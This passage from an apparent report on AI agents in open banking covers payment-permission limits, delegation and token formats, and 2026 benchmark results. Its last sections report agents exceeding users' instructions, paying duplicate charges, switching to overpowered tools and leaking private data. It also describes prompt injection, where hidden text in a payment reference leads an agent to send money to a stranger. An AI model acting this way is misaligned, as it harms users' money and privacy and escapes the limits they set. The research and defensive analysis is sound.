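According to Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, the third party must either let Maya choose the limits or fill them in and let her change them. It must also make sure the limits are "sufficiently narrow" for the service. This gives her more say than she has over her data in Australia, where the firm can insist on its package. But once she has confirmed the permission, nobody can edit its limits. To lower the £500 limit in June, she would have to cancel the permission and set up another.

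The bank checks that the money is going to the account in the permission's payee field. But the third party is responsible for establishing that the account is Maya's, and must be able to prove it if challenged. If the wrong account is entered at the start, payments to it would therefore pass every later check.

For payments other than sweeping, the third party can leave the payee blank and name one each time it pays. It can also leave out the amounts. A bank may accept this only if it has a contract with the third party. Contracts therefore restrict shopping agents that can't name the merchant in advance more than the technical format does. *Creating a cVRP Consent*, from the payments company Modulr, gives a narrower commercial example that names one merchant and sets limits of £250 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month.

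### Which transfers the bank accepts

The third party must not send a payment outside the limits, and the bank must not carry one out. When a payment would break a limit on amount or date, the bank returns an error identifying the field, according to Open Banking's *Domestic VRPS*.

Whether a payment breaks the monthly limit depends on what counts as a month. A month can start on the day Maya consents, so that hers run from the 10th to the 9th, or it can be a calendar month. With calendar months, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left. Maya consents on 10 March, which leaves 22 of the 31 days, so her limit for March would be £500 × 22/31, or £354.84. The table shows how the bank would treat the same requests under each method.

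| Date | Request | Months from 10 March | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | £200 | Accepted, £200 used | Accepted, £200 used |
| 18 March | £250 | Rejected, over £200 | Rejected, over £200 |
| 18 March | £150 | Accepted, £350 used | Accepted, £350 used |
| 27 March | £200 | Rejected, would reach £550 | Rejected, would reach £550 |
| 27 March | £150 | Accepted, £500 used | Rejected, over £354.84 |
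| 2 April | £50 | Rejected, would reach £550 | Accepted, £50 used |
| 10 April | £200 | Accepted, £200 used in the new month | Accepted, £250 used |
| 11 April | £100 to a different savings account | Rejected, wrong payee | Rejected, wrong payee |

By 11 April the agent has moved £700 under one method and £600 under the other. Rejected payments don't count towards the total, so the agent can ask again for a smaller amount on the same day. Refunds don't restore the allowance, so if the savings bank had sent back the £150 from 18 March, the agent would still have used £350.

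The way months are counted also affects the six-month total. If they run from 10 March, Maya gets six full periods, or £3,000. If they are calendar months, she gets £354.84 for March, £500 for each month from April to August, and another £500 for the first nine days of September, because the bank reduces the limit only for the first period. That adds up to £3,354.84. The £3,000 half-year limit in her permission would make no difference under the first method, but would block the extra £354.84 under the second.

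Open Banking's *Version control* (2026) records April corrections to two date errors in the standard's own worked examples. In one example, a month ended the day before it began, and in the other, a yearly limit started a day late. Banks and third parties each keep their own count, so if their dates differ by a day, an agent could plan a transfer that the bank then refuses.

Maya's limits still allow some things she might assume they prevent. The permission doesn't cap the number of payments, so an agent can move £500 within a minute by sending £200, £200 and £100. It can also use up one month's allowance on 9 April and the next month's on 10 April, moving £1,000 in two days. A daily limit of £200 would prevent the first and cut the second to £400.

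The limits also apply to each permission separately. If two helper agents work under one permission from Maya, the bank caps their combined transfers at £500 a month. If she gives a similar permission to a second provider, the two providers can together move £1,000 a month, even into the same savings account. The standard sets no maximum number of permissions.

### How an agent can stay within the limits and miss the rent

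Maya's rent, due on the first of each month, rises from £900 to £1,050 on 1 July. On 28 June she has £1,400 in her current account and expects no more money before the rent is due. The agent finds rent of £900 in her past transactions and calculates that £500 is spare. It moves £200 that day, £200 on 29 June and £100 on 30 June.

Every transfer goes to the right account and is within the £200 limit. The transfers total exactly £500 for the month that began on 10 June, and the permission runs until September. If the agent first asks the bank whether the money is available, the bank correctly answers that it is. On 1 July Maya has £900, which is £150 less than she needs.

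The agent can't move the money back, either. Under Open Banking's definition, sweeping permissions only cover payments out of a current account, and hers names the savings account as the payee. She has to notice the problem and move £150 back herself.

The read permission may have contributed to the mistake. If Maya pays her rent by standing order and has already updated it, the bank's standing order data would show that the next payment is £1,050. An agent with access only to balances and transactions wouldn't see this. A narrow read permission protects her privacy, but it can also leave the agent with less information for deciding what she can afford. Data minimisation doesn't forbid the extra access here, since a service that moves spare cash reasonably needs to know about upcoming bills, but the firm has to think to ask for it.

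### Amounts and dates against "only if I can spare it"

A computer can check an amount, a payee or a date by comparing the request with the record, and two competent programs should reach the same answer. An instruction like "only if I can spare it" requires a forecast of Maya's bills and income and a judgement about how much risk she would accept, and two sensible people looking at the same account could disagree. The bank has no field for such an instruction, so it exists only in what she told the agent and in how the provider's software treats it. Whether agents reliably follow such instructions has to be tested by experiment.

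A number can replace part of the judgement. A rule that the agent must leave at least £1,200 in the account would have allowed the first £200 transfer and blocked the other two, and Maya could have paid her rent. The bank knows her balance, so it could easily check this rule. But the VRP standard has no field for a minimum balance, and banks can't add their own limits to sweeping permissions. For now the provider would have to enforce the rule, preferably in ordinary code that checks each transfer after the AI model proposes it, so that the model can't override it.

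A weekly limit, which the standard does support, would have helped by luck. Weeks counted from 10 March happen to restart on 30 June, so with a limit of £150 a week, the agent could have moved £150 on 28 June and another £150 on 30 June. That would have left £1,100, £50 more than the rent.

These numbers only approximate what Maya wants, and they fail when her circumstances change. The £1,200 minimum would have been too low if her rent had risen to £1,250, and it might have blocked transfers she could easily afford in a month when her salary arrived a day before the rent was due. Someone has to revise the number, and she hired the agent partly to avoid doing that.

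The provider is also legally required to set limits that suit the customer's circumstances. According to Open Banking's guidance on sweeping, the FCA expects firms to put customers' wellbeing at the centre of how they design and run their services. These duties give Maya grounds to complain after 1 July, but they don't stop the transfer on 30 June.

She can still choose the checkable limits to allow for the agent's bad judgement. With a limit of £500 a month, the agent could take up to £1,000 from her current account in two days, by moving £500 on the last day of one month and £500 on the first of the next. If she couldn't manage without £1,000 at that point, the limit is too high. In her case the money would still be in her savings, so a mistake would mean a late rent payment and perhaps a fee. An agent that spent the same £500 on a non-refundable flight could pass the same kinds of check,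 but she couldn't get the money back.

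## How do agent-permission designs record what an agent may do?

The record of Maya's payment permission at her bank has fields for the payee, the amounts and the dates, but none for which agent is acting, which helper agents have received part of the work, or what she wanted. Engineers who work on AI agents have proposed formats that would fill some of these gaps. Most extend OAuth 2.0, which open banking already uses, so a bank could build on its existing system. The formats differ mainly in who signs the permission, which determines what the bank can check for itself.

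### When the agent uses the customer's own credential

The crudest arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent presents a credential the bank cannot tell apart from Maya's own. She might give the agent her password, or ask a browser agent to work in a window where she has already logged in. The bank sees only a genuine login, so it has no basis for giving the agent tighter limits than Maya's. If the agent shares the login with a helper, the helper can do everything Maya can.

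South (2025) calls the result an audit gap in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login. The service often logs the agent's request as if the person had made it. If Maya later denied making a transfer, the bank's records would not show whether she or the software had made it.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. The figures cover agents used inside companies, so they are weak evidence about consumer products.

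Open banking already does better than this because the bank knows which licensed firm is making a request, although it can't tell which agent, if any, is behind that request.

### A token that identifies both the user and the agent

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows whom it is acting for. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard known as RFC 8693, defined fields for this. Here is a simplified token that would let Maya's agent read her balances:

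```json
{
  "iss": "mayas-bank",
  "aud": "mayas-bank-accounts",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "savings-agent" },
  "scope": "read_balances",
  "exp": 1781000000
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the party using it. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the scope, and the expiry time. The expiry time is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and here falls on the morning of 9 June 2026.

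Typically, the bank's token-issuing system signs this token. The bank's data interface then checks the signature, and the check would fail if anyone had changed "read_balances" to "payments". The bank can therefore verify that it issued this token to this agent for Maya, but the actor's name is only as reliable as the check the bank made before writing it in.

Suppose the agent wants a helper, run by another company, to compare savings rates. Token exchange would work like this:

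1. The main agent sends its own token to the bank's token service, along with a credential that identifies the helper. It can ask for a narrower scope, such as balances only.
2. The token service checks both credentials and decides whether the helper may act for Maya.
3. It issues a new token, with Maya as the subject, the helper as the actor and the main agent nested inside the "act" field as an earlier actor. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for one minute.
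4. The helper presents the new token to the bank's data interface and never handles the main agent's wider one.

This is a good procedure, but the standard leaves much of the protection optional. The main agent can request the same scope it already has, and the token service decides under its own policy whether to grant it. If the main agent leaves out the helper's credential, the new token names only Maya, so the helper impersonates her.

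Under the standard, the bank must decide whether to allow a request based on Maya, the current actor and the token's other main fields. It must treat the list of earlier actors as information only, so it can use the list afterwards to reconstruct what happened but may not refuse a request because it distrusts a company in the middle of the chain. Those earlier agents haven't signed the new token, so the bank relies on the token service's record of them. That is fine when the bank runs the service, but less so when the chain began elsewhere.

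The standard also does not specify what kind of thing an actor is. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an IETF draft from April 2026, proposes a label for this, so that a bank could distinguish an AI agent from a person or a fixed program. Under the draft, each system decides which actors may act for whom.

Open banking would have to change before Maya's helper could use any of this. UK and Australian banks tie tokens to the licensed firm's certificate, so a bank would reject a token from an unlicensed helper. The licensed firm could make the request itself and pass on the result, but then the bank would again see only the firm.

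### Writing Maya's limits into the permission

Identifying the agent doesn't limit what it can do. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, replaces OAuth's short scope codes with a structured description that a program can read. Its main example is an open banking payment of €123.50 to a named merchant.

Maya's permission could look like this in their format. The type and limit names are illustrative, because the standard leaves them to whoever runs the interface.

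```json
[
  {
    "type": "account_information",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["balances", "transactions", "standing_orders"],
    "valid_until": "2026-09-09"
  },
  {
    "type": "sweeping_payments",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "payee": "Maya's savings account",
    "max_per_payment": "200.00",
    "max_per_month": "500.00",
    "max_total": "3000.00",
    "max_payments_per_month": 3,
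    "min_balance_after": "1200.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "valid_until": "2026-09-09",
    "purpose": "Move spare cash into savings"
  }
]
```

The two blocks separate permission to read from permission to pay. Each block gives the agent every combination of the actions and data types it lists, so listing "read" and "initiate" in one block could allow more than Maya meant.

Say the agent proposes to move x pounds. It has already moved M pounds this month and T pounds in total, in n transfers this month, and the account contains B pounds. The bank would accept the transfer only if all of these were true:

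- x ≤ 200
- M + x ≤ 500
- T + x ≤ 3,000
- n < 3
- B − x ≥ 1,200

The last condition is the minimum balance that would have protected Maya's rent in June. Here her bank could enforce it, so she would no longer depend on the provider's code.

Compared with the UK's open banking version, this permission adds a minimum balance, a cap on the number of payments and a statement of purpose. Maya could also let the agent read her account data and make payments in one request, where the UK uses separate permissions. The bank must return the details of the permission as she granted it, though it can omit some values. An agent that asked for all her accounts would usually learn that she had chosen only one, which might stop it from mistaking missing data for an empty account.

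The signed token can carry these details, so the bank's payment system can read the limits without looking up a separate record. Because the running totals change with every transfer, the token cannot carry them, and the bank still has to keep one tally for M, T and n.

The extra limits work only if the bank has defined them. Under the standard, a bank must reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. If Maya's agent sent "min_balance_after" to a bank that hadn't defined it, the bank would refuse the whole request rather than ignore the limit. That is the safe choice, but an agent dealing with four banks may need four versions of the same permission. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an engineer at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for software to look up the types a bank accepts and learn which details are missing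 from a request. That would help an agent complete its request, but the banks would still have to agree on common fields.

The purpose field is weaker than the others because a bank could show it to Maya and keep it as evidence, but can't test whether a transfer served that purpose. Maya also has a reason to keep some purposes from her bank. If the field read "find a better savings rate elsewhere", the bank would learn that she was thinking of leaving before she had decided to.

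No set of fields will cover every case, and Maya might welcome a £250 transfer that her agent's permission doesn't allow. South's OpenID paper recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent asks the bank to send an approval request to her phone and continues other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that phone approvals can't keep pace with agents. They are probably right for an agent making hundreds of requests an hour, but phone approval suits an unusual transfer every few weeks.

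### A permission that the customer signs

In the designs above, the bank or its token service writes and signs the permission after Maya approves it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a proposal from January of that year, would have her sign it herself. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the kind that ordinary online login already uses. An identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with" button, issues and signs it.
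- The agent ID token describes the agent, from a bare identifier up to its capabilities and known limitations. Maya, or the company that supplies the agent, registers it with the identity provider, and other services can then ask that provider about it.
- The delegation token is new. Maya signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as hashes, which are short codes calculated from their contents. It also sets out the agent's limits and when they expire, and it can include a summary of the goal and an address for logging.

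When the agent contacts a bank, the bank checks Maya's signature and confirms that the two references lead to a valid person and a properly registered agent. Any bank that trusts the identity provider can do this, including a savings bank where she has no account, although that bank would still have to do its own checks on her as a new customer.

A permission signed by Maya would also be better evidence in a dispute, because it wouldn't depend on the records of the firm she was complaining about. But a signature proves only that someone used her key. If the agent's provider kept the key on its own servers and signed whenever she tapped "agree", the evidence would be little better than the provider's own log.

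She would therefore need a key of her own that other organisations accept. According to Mills, 99% of Estonians have a digital ID that they can use to sign documents. The UK has nothing as widely used. EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet, and Otsuka and colleagues suggest that its technology could also be used to authorise agents, though lawmakers designed the wallet for people. Someone in Munich may therefore be able to sign a delegation like this before Maya can.

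The proposal also covers instructions in plain language. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as particular files or accounts. They argue that resource limits should come first, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the AI model. A model would translate the user's instructions into resource limits, which the user would check before they took effect.

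Maya's instruction "only if I can spare it" might become a minimum balance of £1,200 and a ban on payments to anyone else. A bank can enforce those two rules and Maya could easily check them, but she might not notice that they leave out next month's rent rise. Such translations will often lose some of what the user meant, and South and colleagues left testing their reliability to future work.

Her delegation token would link her to one agent. A helper agent would need its own token, so she would have to sign again or the proposal would need one of the methods for passing on authority discussed below.

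### Connecting an assistant through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to outside services. A company puts an MCP server in front of its service, and the server offers a list of tools, such as "get balances", that the model can call. South's OpenID paper describes it as the leading protocol of its kind. Mills reports that the payment companies Stripe and Square have built MCP servers.

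The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth to control access, but authorisation is optional. The rules in its *Authorization* (2025), from the previous version, cover connections over the web, and programs that run locally on the user's machine should not follow them. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, authorisation is still optional in the current version, dated 28 July 2026.

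Suppose a UK account information firm runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and Maya connects a general assistant to it. The assistant requests a token that works only at that server, and Maya logs in and approves. When the assistant calls "get balances", the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the server to confirm that the token was issued for that server. The protocol forbids the server to pass the assistant's token on to Maya's bank, so the server gets her data with a separate token, which the firm obtained from the bank through open banking.

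There are two permissions, one between the assistant and the firm and another between the firm and the bank. The bank can verify only the second. Banning the reuse of tokens is sensible, because a server could otherwise take a token meant for one service and use it at another. But the ban also means that neither the bank nor the firm has a complete record of the path from Maya's request to the data. Tabata (2026) makes a broader point in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation: these connections often involve several systems and organisations, with a separate trust relationship between each pair.

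Otsuka and colleagues list several weaknesses in how MCP handles permissions. An agent with access to a server can generally use every tool there, because the protocol has no separate credential check for each one. A tool call also includes no reference to the consent that justified it. If the account information firm later added a "move money" tool to the same server, the assistant might be able to use it. A careful firm would require a different OAuth scope for payments, and the bank would still apply its own limits, but MCP would not require the separate scope.

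Attackers can exploit this with prompt injection, in which they hide instructions for an AI model in text that it reads. Maya's agent might open a page of savings rates containing a hidden instruction to transfer money. The agent's credentials would all be genuine, so checking them again wouldn't help. But if the agent had only a token for reading balances, it couldn't make the transfer even if it tried to follow the instruction.

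The current version of the protocol has improved how assistants identify themselves. Earlier versions relied on letting any program register with a server, which South's OpenID paper criticised for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. WorkOS reports that the preferred method is now for the client to publish a description of itself at a web address, so a server can at least see whose website it is on. This identifies the application, such as a particular chatbot, but not the specific agent working for Maya that afternoon.

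### Signed mandates for purchases

Shopping agents need a permission that doesn't name the payee in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, provides this by splitting the permission into two signed documents, as South's OpenID paper explains.

Maya first signs an Intent Mandate with her conditions, such as a ticket to Leeds on Friday for no more than £60. When the agent finds one for £48, she approves the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the ticket meets her conditions exactly. The parties to the payment can then check the signatures and compare the £48 cart with the £60 limit.

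The signed mandate is stronger than an ordinary instruction to a chatbot because the seller and the payment companies can check the same document without trusting the agent's account. In Google's original design, the merchant also signs the cart, so the merchant cannot raise the price afterwards. If the agent passes the job to a specialist booking agent, the signed conditions can go with it, and a £75 ticket would fail the check whichever agent chose it. The mandate is less useful for conditions such as "not too early in the morning", unless Maya specifies a time.

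Her bank would have no duty to accept such a mandate for an open banking payment. But an Intent Mandate could be a model for UK shopping permissions that cover more than one merchant, if banks agreed to honour it.

The card networks have started by identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a key Visa has listed, so the shop can tell an approved agent from an anonymous bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. In both cases the network decides which agents to admit, and the issuing bank can recognise the transaction as an agent's. Neither network can tell from this alone whether the purchase was what the customer wanted.

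Mills described both networks as still piloting agent payments in July 2026. He found two families of standards developing, one for commerce and payments and another for identity inside businesses, which don't work with each other. Visa's approval doesn't help an agent when it asks a bank for account data through open banking.

### Why a helper should get less than the agent that hired it

All these designs have a problem when one agent passes work to another. The helper that compares savings rates needs to know Maya's balance and perhaps her present rate, but it doesn't need her transactions or permission to move money. If the main agent gives it the whole permission, a fault in the helper or an attack on it puts £500 a month at risk for no benefit.

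Engineers call the remedy scope attenuation. Each agent in a chain can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add to them. Maya can give her agent only permissions she has over her own account, and the agent can give its helper only permissions it got from her. The same limit applies to every later agent, so none can end up with authority that Maya didn't give.

South's OpenID paper compares two ways of enforcing limits on what an agent may do. One is token exchange, in which the agent asks the bank's token service for a narrower token each time it uses a helper. The bank can then check every step and knows about each helper, but the requests add a delay and every helper depends on the token service being available.

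The alternative lets the agent narrow the token without contacting the bank. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of codes. The bank creates a token and calculates a code s₀ from it with a secret key. To add the restriction "balances only", the agent calculates

s₁ = H(s₀, "balances only")

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. It gives the helper the token, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. When the helper contacts the bank, the bank starts from its secret key, repeats the calculation and checks that it gets s₁. If the helper has deleted the restriction, the codes won't match, and it can't work out s₀ to make them match. The helper can add a further restriction for a helper of its own, in the same way.

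This is the strictest of the designs, since a helper cannot widen its permission even if every company in the chain is careless. But it fits poorly with open banking, because anyone who has a basic macaroon can use it, while UK and Australian banks deliberately refuse tokens from anyone except the firm they issued them to. The bank also learns of a helper only when the helper makes a request, and cancelling a permission that has already been passed down the chain is harder.

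Two permissions can be hard to compare. A limit of £120 a week allows £480 in a month with four weekly payments but £600 in a month with five, so it isn't always narrower than a limit of £500 a month. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests in their format, so each bank has to write rules for its own types. Otsuka and colleagues say no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace authority back to the person, partly because of this lack of a shared vocabulary and partly because there is no widely used token whose chain a service can verify.

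Narrowing each permission also doesn't cap the combined total. Two helpers can each hold a permission within Maya's and together exceed her monthly limit, unless the bank keeps one tally for both. UK banks already keep one tally for each recurring payment permission, so the older system controls totals better than a chain of narrowed tokens with separate counters.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that tokens are the wrong place to record much of what an agent may do, because a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. Their system, which they built at a Huawei research centre, stores each delegation as a link in a graph, from user to agent and from agent to helper. Each link can have conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", and the system checks them when the agent asks to act. These checks apply on top of the organisation's existing rules and can only reduce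 access.

A condition such as "only while the balance is above £1,200" fits this design well. Ibrahim and Li proved formally that adding their layer preserves the existing rules, and measured how much it slowed checks on large artificial examples. They did not test it across several banks. A single company can keep such a graph for its own services. To cover Maya's savings, however, her two banks and her agent's provider would have to share one graph or trust each other's.

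### Who, exactly, is the agent?

According to Mills, the UK doesn't define agent identity or require firms to verify agents, and it has no registry of the companies that operate them. He says a firm therefore has no verified identity to check when an agent makes a payment, applies for a product or requests data, and can't distinguish the agent from an impostor.

This accurately describes an agent that arrives in a browser or fills in a public application form. It is too sweeping for open banking, where the bank can check the licensed firm's certificate and look the firm up in the FCA's register. But the bank would have no public list showing who is responsible for an assistant that the firm connects.

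An agent is also hard to identify because "agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate the AI model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running copy of the program, and the authority a person has given it. A thousand customers might use the same model and configured agent at once, each with a different permission. For most disputes, Maya's bank would need to know which company ran the agent and which customer it was acting for. An investigator might also want the model's version, since an update could change how the agent behaves.

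Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show that the agent was doing what Maya wanted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a properly authenticated agent can then go outside its instructions, because of an attack or its own mistake. An identity system is useful mainly for deciding whom to let in and finding out afterwards who was responsible.

It also creates a privacy risk. If Maya's agent used the same identifier at her bank, her energy company and an online pharmacy, the three could combine their records into a detailed picture of her life. South's OpenID paper suggests techniques that let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has permission to read an account, without revealing the rest. Those techniques are still hard to fit into existing login systems.

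The table compares the legal regimes with the designs. The regimes require firms to be licensed and, in the UK, require payment limits that banks enforce. The designs are better at recording which agent acted and what the customer asked for, but no bank in the three jurisdictions has a general duty to accept them.

| Regime or design | Identity of the agent | Limits | Purpose | Duration | Audit record |
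|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's CDR | The accredited firm, not the agent | Accounts and whole data clusters; no payments | The third party records it; the bank doesn't | Up to 12 months for an individual | Firms' records of consents and data sharing |
| UK open banking | The licensed firm, not the agent | Data types and, for recurring payments, payee and amounts | Only whether payments are sweeping or another type | Optional end date | Bank's record of requests from each firm |
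| EU payment rules | The licensed firm, not the agent | Data categories; usually one payment at a time | The third party's duty | Usually a single payment; for data, renewed authentication | Bank's record of requests from each firm |
| Token exchange | The current agent, with earlier ones listed | Whatever scope the issuer grants | No standard field | Expiry time in each token | The chain of agents, as the issuer recorded it |
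| Rich authorization requests | No standard field, but works alongside token exchange | Any that the bank has defined | Possible, if the bank defines a field | Possible, if the bank defines a field | The permission as granted, which the token can carry |
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | A separate agent ID token | Written into the token and signed by the customer | Can include a summary of the goal | Expiry time in the token | Customer's signature and an optional logging address |
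| Model Context Protocol | The application that connects | One server per token; limits on each tool are up to the server | No link from a tool call to the customer's consent | Lifetime of the token | Separate logs at each server |
| AP2 payment mandates | Depends on the identity system used with it | Conditions such as a maximum price | The customer's signed instruction | A deadline, if she sets one | The signed intent and the signed cart |

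## Do AI agents stay within the limits they are given?

A permission format can record a limit precisely, but it doesn't show whether an agent will respect that limit. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the best models nearly always keep to an explicit rule, such as a budget. Agents are much less reliable when they have to infer the limit from an ordinary request, and weaker models also make mistakes that cost money. Most of the tests use invented users and simulated services, so they are a better guide to which failures to expect than to how often each would happen to Maya.

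### Doing more than the user asked

If a user asks an agent which emails she could delete and it deletes some, it has exceeded her instruction, even if they were all junk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks, 28 of them in finance. For each task, they defined in advance what would count as finishing it and which actions would exceed the instruction. They then ran four models on every task in a simulated workspace, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total.

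The agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Among runs where the agent completed the task, the rate was 19.1%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in what tempted the agent to overstep its limits. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when an outsider had planted a malicious instruction, and in 23.5% when the temptation was ordinary, such as a vague request or a shortcut around a tedious procedure. A provider that guarded only against fraudsters would therefore miss many of these breaches.

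Agents could avoid many oversteps by checking with the user, but they do so less often than they say they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which the model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. When the models only had to judge a proposed action, they often said that the agent should ask. All ten asked less often when they had to carry out the task with simulated tools, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A provider that tests its agent by questioning it will therefore overestimate how often it checks with the user.

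Three of the models were also tested on cases where a written policy settled the right answer, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. This is encouraging for anyone writing a mandate with explicit rules, such as "Never pay an account I haven't named". An instruction like "sort out my savings" leaves the agent to guess where its authority ends, which people also find hard. Pochampally had three computer-science students label the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79.

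### Spending someone else's money

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them small budgets and tasks, such as valuing a company, that required them to buy data. The sellers were simulated, but the agents made real payments in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Some sellers charged more than their listed price or asked agents to pay again for data they already had. An agent failed a task if it gave a wrong answer, misreported its expenses or paid a charge it should have refused.

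The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of the models passed.

| Model | Calculation and accounting (27 tasks) | Buying within a budget (27 tasks) | Dishonest sellers and other traps (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9 | 100 | 26.9 |
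| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9 | 74.1 | 7.7 |

Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but still lost money to dishonest sellers. When a seller asked it to pay twice, it did so in all nine cases, while Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused in all nine. In one task the duplicate charge was a tenth of a cent and the client's budget was 2.4 cents, so a spending cap would not have caught it, but a check against the agent's own receipts would have.

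These results come from one run per task and involve very small sums of money. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the models and has a commercial interest in agents that make payments. Still, the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance, and Maya is unlikely to know which model her agent uses.

Identity checks would not detect an overcharge either. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of a genuine seller that delivers a real service but charges 30% above its own listed price. The seller's identity is valid, and six of the twenty types of fraud in that test have the same form.

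An agent can also pay the correct price for the wrong product. In a case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the buyer set a maximum price of $140 and a minimum warranty of one year, and asked the agent to prioritise quality among the products that qualified. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one for $91 with a quality score of 82 and passed over another at $108 that scored 96. The platform accepted the order because it met the price and warranty limits, the two that a computer could check.

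Longer shopping lists are even harder for agents. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), the best of 22 agent configurations fully succeeded on 61.2% of 291 tasks that involved filling a basket within a budget and choosing among coupons. Searching for a savings account with a bonus rate, a minimum deposit and a withdrawal penalty is a similar task.

### Using stronger tools and sharing more data than necessary

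*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or overwrite the company database. Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first attempt but worked on the second.

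Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but tool errors affected even these models. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it used one after two ordinary tools had failed. Banks' interfaces also sometimes fail, and an agent that had both an open banking token and Maya's password might respond to an outage by logging in with the password.

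Agents also pass on too much of the personal data they hold. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a list that also included personal shopping. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 13.7% and still included everything the recipient needed in 81.2%, so an agent can be useful while leaking far less.

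*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 12 agents, with 936 tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The best agent leaked private information to someone who should not have had it in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst did so in 94.4%. The agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. This pattern is a bad sign for bank data, because the most revealing item in a list of transactions may be the name of a clinic, which is harder to recognise as sensitive than a card number.

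Both tests exaggerate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios that provoke leaks, and they use their figures to rank agents rather than to estimate everyday behaviour. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which a trial agent had leaked something.

### Instructions hidden in the data

Suppose a stranger sends Maya a penny with the payment reference "add a penguin joke". Her bank includes the reference in the transaction data it sends to her agent, as it should. When she asks what she spent last month, the AI model receives her question and the reference together as text, and it may answer correctly and then tell her a joke about penguins. This is a harmless prompt injection, but a criminal could use the same method to try to cause harm.

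AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the standard test of whether AI agents stay within the limits they are given. It gives an agent ordinary jobs in simulated banking, workplace, travel and chat environments, and plants an instruction in the data the agent will read. The banking part pairs 16 user tasks with 9 planted goals, making 144 cases, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). Testers count how often the agent carries out the planted goal and how often it still does what the user wanted.

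An agent can do what the user asked and exceed its limits in the same run. In a banking case described in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), the user asks how much she spent on a New Year's gift, and the subject line of one payment contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered her question correctly but also followed the planted instruction, so she would have had no reason to suspect anything until she checked her balance.

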